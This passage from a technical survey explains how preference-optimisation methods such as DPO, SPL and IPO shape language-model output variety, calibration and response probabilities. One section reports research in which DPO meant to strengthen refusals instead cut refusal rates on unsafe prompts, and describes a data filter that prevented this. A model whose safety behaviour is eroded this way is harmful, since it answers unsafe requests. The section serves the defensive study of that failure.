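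### Quality and variety in chat

For their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue dataset for 5,000 steps. They kept λ at 0.1 and varied τ/λ from 1 to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the ordinary DPO model at decoding temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three common filters that discard improbable tokens.

They measured variety over 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, using the distance between numerical representations of the texts and a language model's ratings of logical disagreement and of differences in content. They measured quality by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, by the score from a separate reward model, and by the cross-entropy relative to the reference policy. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with a raised decoding temperature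 on all nine pairings of these measures, and it beat every filtered version on six of them.

The difference was easy to see in two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The DPO model often called the doctor Amelia. At a decoding temperature of 1.4, its names varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. SPL at τ/λ = 2 also increased the variety, with much less broken text.

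Quality still fell as τ rose. With λ at 0.1, the amplification of majorities stops at τ/λ = 10, near the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues tested. Their best results were between that point and ordinary DPO, so the setting recommended on theoretical grounds for proportional representation was not the best in practice.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics

A wider spread of outputs should help most when a program can check answers and the model is allowed many attempts. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and from the harder MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer, where T is the decoding temperature.

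| Problems | Attempts | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | SPL, τ/λ = 1.1 | SPL, τ/λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

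Ordinary DPO did best on medium problems, and on easy problems when the model had a single attempt. SPL did better only on hard problems with many attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

Part of the explanation is that 30 to 40 per cent of DPO's 128 final answers duplicated earlier ones. The rest follows from the probability of succeeding at least once in N attempts, which is 1 − (1 − q)^N if each attempt succeeds with probability q. Raising q from 1 to 1.5 per cent lifts the chance of success in 128 attempts from 72 to 86 per cent, while lowering it from 34 to 24 per cent makes almost no difference. A flatter policy can therefore lose accuracy on easy problems with little effect on its chance of success over many attempts, and gain on hard ones.

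The size of SPL's advantage is uncertain. Which of its two settings works better depends on the dataset, and with the worse one SPL scores below DPO on hard GSM8K problems. On hard MATH problems, SPL beats DPO sampled at a slightly raised temperature by just over one percentage point. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems. A developer who needs only a little more variety could probably get it by changing the decoding settings, without retraining.

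### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D with the correct answers. DPO left the model less well calibrated than it was before preference training. With SPL, raising τ/λ improved calibration until it was better than before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's. At ratios slightly above 1, SPL was both more accurate and better calibrated than DPO. A higher τ acts directly on these probabilities, so this is the result that follows most closely from the theory.

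### Changing the divergence instead

Another proposal is to keep a single β and replace the KL divergence. The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's responses, whereas forward KL averages over the reference policy's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual account that reverse KL concentrates probability on a few high-reward responses, while forward KL spreads it over all plausible ones. f-DPO, a generalisation of DPO, lets developers choose among these and other divergences.

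Slocum and colleagues trained f-DPO with seven divergences between reverse and forward KL. They stopped at forward KL because models trained beyond it produced incoherent text, whereas SPL's outputs did not become nonsense even at τ/λ = 11. They plotted this comparison without giving scores, so it is weaker evidence than their results on mathematics.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that changing the divergence helps. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* shows that the bias from the reference policy remains when the divergence changes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty in reinforcement learning produces a different target distribution, which need not cover every good response. The strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than the choice of divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disagrees, at least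 for verifiable rewards, and argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to prevent the loss of variety.

### When sharpening helps

Amplifying a majority is useful if the minority labels are mistakes. Suppose every rater prefers A to B but clicks the wrong button a fifth of the time, so the data show an 80/20 split. A policy that reproduced this split would give B, which nobody wants, 20 per cent of the time, while DPO at β = 0.1 would almost never give it. But the data could look the same if a fifth of raters sincerely preferred B, and it is impossible to tell the two cases apart from comparisons alone.

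Slocum and colleagues accept this point. They suggest that noise in the dataset may be one reason quality falls at high τ, and they compare lowering the temperature to taking a majority vote, which cancels random errors. They choose an intermediate τ, which removes some noise without raising every share to the tenth power.

How much sharpening is justified depends on why raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style. Simple noise accounts for less of the disagreement than is assumed in standard reward models. This favours a higher τ, although a developer may still prefer one consistent style to a faithful mixture of styles.

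Omura and colleagues, who also used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, got results that suggest the opposite. They set τ slightly below λ, which makes the policy sharper than DPO's. Averaged over three training runs, τ/λ = 0.95 raised the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 28.8 to 30.7 per cent. A ratio of 0.9 raised the GSM8K score from 26.4 to 28.8 per cent, though GSM8K scores varied by about two points between runs. Scores also rose slightly on two other benchmarks.

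Neither a sharper nor a flatter policy is better in general. Omura and colleagues found that when the model had repeated attempts, a sharper policy remained better on GSM8K, but a ratio of 1.1 was better on HumanEval once the model had more than 100 attempts. They attribute this difference to coding tasks having more valid solutions. Their results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that flattening helped only on the hardest mathematics problems.

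### β and the size of the updates

In DPO, β affects how far training gets as well as where the optimum lies. The gradient of the loss contains a factor of β, so lowering β weakens the pull of the prior and also shrinks every update. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate and measured its KL divergence from the reference model. The final divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002. At still lower values of β, the divergence fell again and the model barely moved.

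Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to its margin falls below a small threshold. This gradient starts at β/2, so the pair has no effect if β/2 is already below the threshold. The model moves most when β is about 4.6 times the threshold, which put the peak near β = 0.003 in these runs. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 lies above this peak, so lowering β within that range does allow more movement, as the standard interpretation predicts. The effect is easiest to see with plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers rescale each update, which hides much of the effect until β is very small.

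The loss is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because it depends only on the product of β and the change in log-odds between winner and loser. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Rescaling the loss can remove β's direct effect on update size without changing the optimum. In SPL, τ multiplies the gradient as β does here, so comparing values of τ at one learning rate can mix a change of target with a change of training speed.

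## Why a single comparison drives the losing response towards zero

DPO's optimal policy depends on the share of raters who prefer each response, but many datasets have only one label per pair. The observed share for the winner is then 100 per cent, even if a larger group of raters would be almost evenly split. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the DPO loss for such a pair is lowest when the loser has zero probability, whatever the value of β.

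This result describes the minimum of the loss, but training stops before reaching it. How far the losing response's probability falls in practice depends on how quickly the updates shrink and how much the model learns from similar pairs.

### No finite best margin

Suppose many raters compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefers y to y′. If m is the margin of y over y′, the average DPO loss over these labels is

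−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, the predicted preference minus the observed one. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, at m = log( p/(1 − p) ). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for any function that predicts preferences from a prompt and two responses. The best margin is 0.1 if 52.5 per cent of raters prefer y, and 4.6 if 99 per cent do. At 100 per cent, the slope is negative for every finite m, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

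The margin is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so an infinite margin requires an infinite change in log-odds at any β. Raising β to keep the policy near the reference therefore does not change the optimum for this pair, which still gives the losing response zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and his co-authors conclude that the effect of the KL penalty weakens as the preferences approach certainty.

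One explanation for the problem is that the objective uses log-odds as the reward, so a tiny gain near certainty counts as much as a large gain near an even split. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent adds about one unit of reward, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.6 per cent.

This can happen even when the true preference is not nearly certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair on which 80 per cent of raters agree. Three labels on that pair will be unanimous about half the time, and a single label will always appear unanimous because there is nothing to contradict it. The label may also be wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous.

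### Two good answers

If two answers have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 52.5 per cent of raters will prefer the better one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. If these are the only two possible answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 per cent, the optimal policy gives the better one 73 per cent and the other 27 per cent.

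With only one label, nothing in the DPO loss stops training at that point. If the rater chose the better answer, training keeps lowering the probability of an answer that is almost as good. The rater chooses the slightly worse answer 47.5 per cent of the time, and DPO then suppresses the better one. In both cases a high-reward response loses probability because the label records which answer won but not how close the comparison was.

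When the pair has many labels, the updates from the two answers' wins nearly cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO's expected gradient, which weights each pair by the true preference probability minus the modelled one. For these two answers, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 0.1.

### Do the updates explode?

For a single label, the slope of the loss is σ(m) − 1, which equals −σ(−m). In terms of the margin, the DPO gradient for the pair is then

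−β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

Several papers warn that this gradient becomes unstable as the loser's probability falls. *Energy Rank Alignment* (Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that −log π(y_l|x) goes to infinity. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that the gradient becomes extremely large, because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. *SGDPO* (2025) measures both responses' probabilities relative to the reference and finds that the loss is more sensitive to the loser's once it is the smaller of the two.

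These calculations assume that training adjusts the probabilities directly, but a network outputs scores, which the softmax function exponentiates and normalises into probabilities. A small change in a response's score changes its probability roughly in proportion to that probability, which cancels the division by π.

The cancellation is exact in a simple model where each possible response has its own adjustable score. In this model, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the score of a response z is 1 − π(z) if z is y, and −π(z) otherwise. Subtracting the loser's derivatives from the winner's leaves +1 for the winner's score, −1 for the loser's and zero for every other response. The update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, in proportion to βσ(−m). This factor is at most β/2 for a pair that DPO already ranks correctly, and it shrinks to zero as the margin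 m grows.

A language model scores tokens instead of whole responses, but the same limit applies to each token. The total gradient can grow with the length of the response, but not without bound as the response becomes less probable. Division by a vanishing probability therefore does not explain instability in a DPO run, at least while the network's scores change smoothly with its weights.

The more serious problem is that the updates fade slowly when β is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a small β keeps them active over a wider range of examples. The table shows how the weight σ(−m) falls as training on one label widens the margin. The last column gives the time plain gradient descent takes to reach each margin in the simple model, as a multiple of the time it takes to reach a margin of 0.1.

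| Margin | Predicted preference | Change in odds at β = 0.1 | Weight σ(−m) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7-fold | 0.48 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 22,000-fold | 0.27 | 13 |
| 2 | 88% | 490 million-fold | 0.12 | 41 |
| 3 | 95% | 11 trillion-fold | 0.05 | 108 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5 × 10^21-fold | 0.007 | 740 |

For the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, training should stop in the first row. By the second row, the odds have changed by a factor of 22,000 instead of 2.7, and the weight is still more than half its initial value. After that, the margin grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the losing response's probability approaches zero but never reaches it in finite time.

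### How far training gets

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO gave all the probability to response a at every β they tried. But they trained for 18,000 steps on batches of nine pairs, so the policy was trained on each comparison about 54,000 times. They also used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so undoes much of the damping. The experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how far the losing response's probability falls when a language model is trained on each pair only a few times.

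An experiment by Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, is closer to ordinary practice. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset for five or six passes. On held-out pairs, the log-odds of the winner against the loser rose by 14.45 on average, multiplying the odds by nearly two million. At β = 0.1, that change would give a predicted preference of 81 per cent for the winner. The losers became far less probable, but the margin was still small enough for DPO to keep widening it.

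### Where the lost probability goes

Chennakesavalu and colleagues go further and state that with one observation per prompt, the optimal DPO policy gives the winner a probability of 1. That follows only if there are just two possible responses, because the winner's probability must then rise to 1 as the loser's falls to 0. With a third response, the loser's probability can fall to 0 without the winner's reaching 1, since the loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's.

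Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser 40 per cent each and a third response 20 per cent. The table compares three policies at β = 0.1.

| | Winner | Loser | Third response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.00004 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.000002 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Policy C | 0.04 | below 10^−10 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.127 |

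Policies A and B have the same loss, although the winner's probability has doubled in A and fallen by nine tenths in B. Policy C has a lower loss than A, with the winner's probability still at 4 per cent. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by plotting the loss, which is lowest when the loser's probability is close to zero, whatever the winner's probability. The third response may be better or worse than both of the others, but no rater has compared it with anything, so the data contain no information about its quality.

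Training cannot end up at a policy like B or C in the simple model with a separate score for each response. Every update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, so the winner always gains probability, reaching 99.7 per cent at a margin of 1. In the three-response experiment, the winner ended up with all the probability partly because it had beaten both alternatives.

A language model uses the same weights to score every response, so an update meant for one pair also changes the scores of other responses, and the winner can lose probability along with the loser. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the winners' log-probability fell by 11.9 on average. The single-comparison argument therefore explains why DPO keeps lowering the loser's probability, but not why the winner's can fall too.

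### A finite target: IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the log-odds with a reward that cannot become infinite. The reward of a response is its win rate w(y), the probability that it beats a random response from the policy that generated the data. The objective otherwise keeps the form it has in RLHF, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( w(y)/β ). For any two responses, this policy changes the log-odds relative to the reference by

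h(y, y′) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the change is never larger than 1/β.

To turn this into a loss, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The win rates are unknown, so they replace w(y) − w(y′) with a label I, which is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses. Over randomly drawn pairs, this works because h is a term for y minus the same term for y′, and both responses come from the same distribution. Multiplying h by the label therefore gives the same average as multiplying it by the difference in win rates. This product is the only part of the expanded square that involves both the policy and the labels.

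Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order:

½ [ ( h − 1/β )² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²),

where h is now the change in log-odds of the winner against the loser. The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss

( h − 1/(2β) )².

The IPO loss is therefore lowest when the margin βh is exactly one half, and training pulls the policy back if it overshoots. If there are only two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, a response that always wins gets 99.3 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1, 62 per cent at β = 1 and 51 per cent at β = 10. The DPO optimum is 100 per cent at all three values.

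IPO's drawback is that every pair with a single label has the same target. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, observes that this exaggerates close preferences and understates clear ones. For the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, IPO's target at β = 0.1 is to change the odds by a factor of 148, while the Bradley-Terry optimum is 2.7. If 95 per cent of raters agree on a pair, that optimum is about six trillion, but IPO's target is still 148. Rho instead trains a reward model to estimate how clear each preference is, which brings back the extra stage that DPO removed.

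Even with more labels, IPO and DPO would give different results, because IPO maximises win rates, not Bradley-Terry rewards. If the two close answers were the only ones possible and had unlimited labels, IPO at β = 0.1 would change their odds by a factor of only 1.3. A value of β that suits one method may therefore not suit the other.

Hu and colleagues point out that the DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through the same log-ratio, so IPO also leaves the winner's own probability unconstrained. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, the winners' log-probability still fell under IPO, though only by about 1.

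### Smoothing the labels

Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the DPO version, called conservative DPO, to Mitchell. Its loss for one pair is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

This is the loss for many raters with p = 1 − ε, so the best margin is finite, at log( (1 − ε)/ε ). If the margin exceeds this value, the gradient changes sign and training raises the loser's probability relative to the winner's.

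A finite margin can still be very large. At β = 0.1, smoothing with ε = 0.1 allows the odds to change by a factor of 3.5 billion, ε = 0.2 by a factor of a million, and ε = 0.4 by a factor of 58. To reach the correct factor of 2.7 for the two close answers, ε would have to be 0.475, which would erase nearly all the information in labels on clearer pairs. When β is small, the amounts of smoothing that seem natural as estimates of label error do little to protect a good losing response.

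Chowdhury and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that smoothing biases the loss. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

If a known fraction ε of labels has been flipped at random, the noise-corrected loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels. But it makes the suppression worse for an isolated pair, because the weight on the update is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) rather than DPO's σ(−m). At ε = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.625 at a margin of zero towards 0.125 as the margin m grows, so the push on the losing response weakens but never stops.

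Even so, robust DPO did better than both plain and conservative DPO when Chowdhury and colleagues trained on noisy labels for film reviews and for Anthropic's dialogues. This is probably because the model learned from many similar pairs at once, so the flipped labels offset the others and an unbiased average mattered more than the best margin for any one pair.

### Early stopping and extra labels

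Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as the usual practical defence. It works because the margin takes time to grow, but it does not account for how close a preference is. In the simple model, pairs seen equally often in training have the same margin, whether raters would split 52 to 48 or 99 to 1. Stopping early enough for the close pairs therefore leaves the clear ones under-trained.

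They suggest that standard RLHF benefits from a similar effect. The reward model has the same unbounded optimum on single labels, but developers regularise it, and in practice it underfits. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This advantage comes from how developers train reward models, not from the loss, so it could disappear if they trained one for long enough on the same labels.

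Collecting several labels per pair addresses the cause directly. Five raters would be unanimous on the 52.5 per cent pair only 6 per cent of the time, but on an 80 per cent pair a third of the time. Small panels also give rough estimates. A 3–2 vote implies a preference of 60 per cent, which at β = 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 58. Distinguishing 52.5 per cent from an even split would take hundreds of votes, and on a fixed budget each repeated label leaves one fewer prompt that can be labelled.

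Better estimates of the raters' preferences may not lead to better text. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on soft labels, such as the share of votes for each response, and found that the conservative DPO loss modelled preferences well but did not always improve the text when the model picked the most likely token at each step. Chennakesavalu and colleagues compute the target preference from a known reward when one is available, so they need no votes.

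### Learning from similar prompts

The strongest defence of DPO is that a language model does not learn each pair separately. Suppose a thousand prompts each have a polite answer and a blunt one, and 52.5 per cent of raters prefer the polite answer. With one label per prompt, about 525 labels favour politeness and 475 favour bluntness. If the model can learn only a general preference for politeness, the same margin applies to every pair, and the loss is lowest when that margin is 0.1, as it would be if many raters had labelled each pair.

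Chowdhury and colleagues give this argument a formal basis. They prove that the gap in reward between the trained policy and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. The bound holds without repeated labels on any pair, but it assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalisation, and that the reference policy covers the relevant kinds of response. The bound is also weak when d is much larger than n, as when a developer fine-tunes billions of weights on a few hundred thousand pairs.

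A network of that size can learn the general preference and also lower the loss further by memorising individual exceptions. A single pass over the data limits memorisation because the model trains on each label only once, and further passes make it easier. However, a model that has learned only a general preference for politeness will be polite even on prompts where most raters wanted a blunt answer.

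## How preferred responses lose probability during training

In a model with a separate score for each response, every DPO update raises the preferred response's probability. In real language models, preferred responses often lose probability along with rejected ones. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table gives average log-probabilities.

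| Passes over the data | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, as the loss requires, while the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61. The same pattern appears in shorter runs, which are more typical than a thousand passes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, found that the implicit rewards of both responses became negative at every β they plotted between 0.02 and 0.2, though they fell less at higher β. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that process images as well as text, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined.

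*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and distinguished two forms. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as rewordings of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removed most of these possible causes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one pass of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability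 during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred, rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
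| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred token went mainly to variants of it, such as "yes" in lower case, so the displacement was benign. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning and in models trained with the IPO loss.

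### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues attribute these results to how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. A DPO update moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, and the update also changes the scores of all other tokens.

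Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). Moving the hidden state by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1, so the probabilities become 49, 6 and 45 per cent. The loss has improved because the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 3 to about 8, but both tokens have lost probability to "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

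The DPO gradient gives a more general condition. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, which changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The preferred response therefore loses probability when g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This requires the rejected response's gradient, g_l, to be longer than g_w and to point in a similar enough direction. If g_l is twice as long, for example, the preferred response loses probability when the angle between the gradients is below 60 degrees. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses shortens g_w, because the model has little left to learn from them. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports a result consistent with this: displacement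 is worse after longer fine-tuning.

Computing these gradients for every pair would be expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation treats hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely. It also sets a group of coefficients to 1, although they vary between −2 and 2, because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested.

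Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the inner product of their final hidden states, did not predict these losses.

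The score also depends on length. Almost all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response raises the score by adding more terms. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter data.

### Training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

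DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both of the model's responses were refusals, so DPO had to separate two refusals, much as it had to separate "No" from "Never". Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, reduced refusals by about as much as training on the full dataset.

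Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 per cent had a similar effect, but refusal rates still fell when more of the data was kept. Most of the harmful pairs contained two responses of the same type, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. That rule works for refusals because the two types are easy to tell apart, whereas the CHES score does not require sorting responses into types.

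Discarding 85 to 95 per cent of a dataset is a major drawback, and the discarded pairs may still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which uses difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of dropping them. In tests with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two earlier remedies for displacement.

### Unequal gradients

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) attributes displacement to an imbalance between the DPO loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The paper finds that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x). As the rejected response becomes improbable, training therefore mostly lowers its probability further, and the preferred response's probability falls with it because the two share tokens and patterns. The lost probability spreads over responses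 that appear in no pair.

These derivatives overstate the imbalance, because training adjusts the network's scores rather than its probabilities directly. The imbalance can lower the preferred response's probability only if the two responses overlap. Razin and colleagues' account is also based on this overlap.

Yan and colleagues predict less damage when the rejected response starts out probable, as it does when the model being trained generated it. They tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models, and GPT-4 marked the solutions out of 5. The table gives the percentage of solutions that received full marks. "Own" means that the model being trained generated the response, while "other" means that a preferred response came from the dataset or a rejected one came from another model.

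| Preferred, rejected | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own, own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Other, own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own, other | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Other, other | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The smaller model's results fit the prediction well, since it got worse in both settings where the rejected responses came from another model. But the larger model's results don't, because it did second best when it had written neither the preferred nor the rejected response.

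Yan and colleagues also tried a lower β for the rejected response than for the preferred one, which slows the rejected response's fall in probability. On a poetry task with the preferred response's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β improved performance at first, but performance stopped improving consistently below 0.08. They suggest that training then becomes too much like ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

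### The squeezing effect

According to Ren and Sutherland, when every response they track is losing probability, the model's own most likely continuation is gaining it. When an update lowers the log-probability of one token, the softmax gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gets the largest increase, and after normalisation most others lose probability.

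Suppose the most likely response has a probability of 80 per cent, the preferred response 10 per cent, the rejected response 0.01 per cent and one other response the rest. An update that lowers the rejected response's score by 1 raises the most likely response's score by 0.8 and the preferred response's by 0.1. The most likely response's probability rises to 89 per cent and the preferred response's falls to 5.5 per cent, even though the update did not target the preferred response. The effect is strongest when the model is already confident and the rejected response is already improbable.

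However, when the response is a single token and each token has its own score, DPO's upward push on the winner exactly cancels the squeezing, so only the winner's and loser's scores change. Longer winning and losing responses diverge after a few tokens, so the upward and downward pushes then act on different contexts and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland say the effect is more complicated when both pushes act together, and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

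Ren and Sutherland's experiments used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected responses and rewordings of both all lost probability. To find what gained probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. Over eight passes, the log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90. A sequence of locally likely tokens need not be a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on such tokens may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

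They also tested a counterintuitive remedy, fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so lowering their probability should cause less squeezing. The table gives the win rate against the usual procedure.

| Passes of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
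| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse until DPO began, and better afterwards. Other responses also lost probability more slowly.

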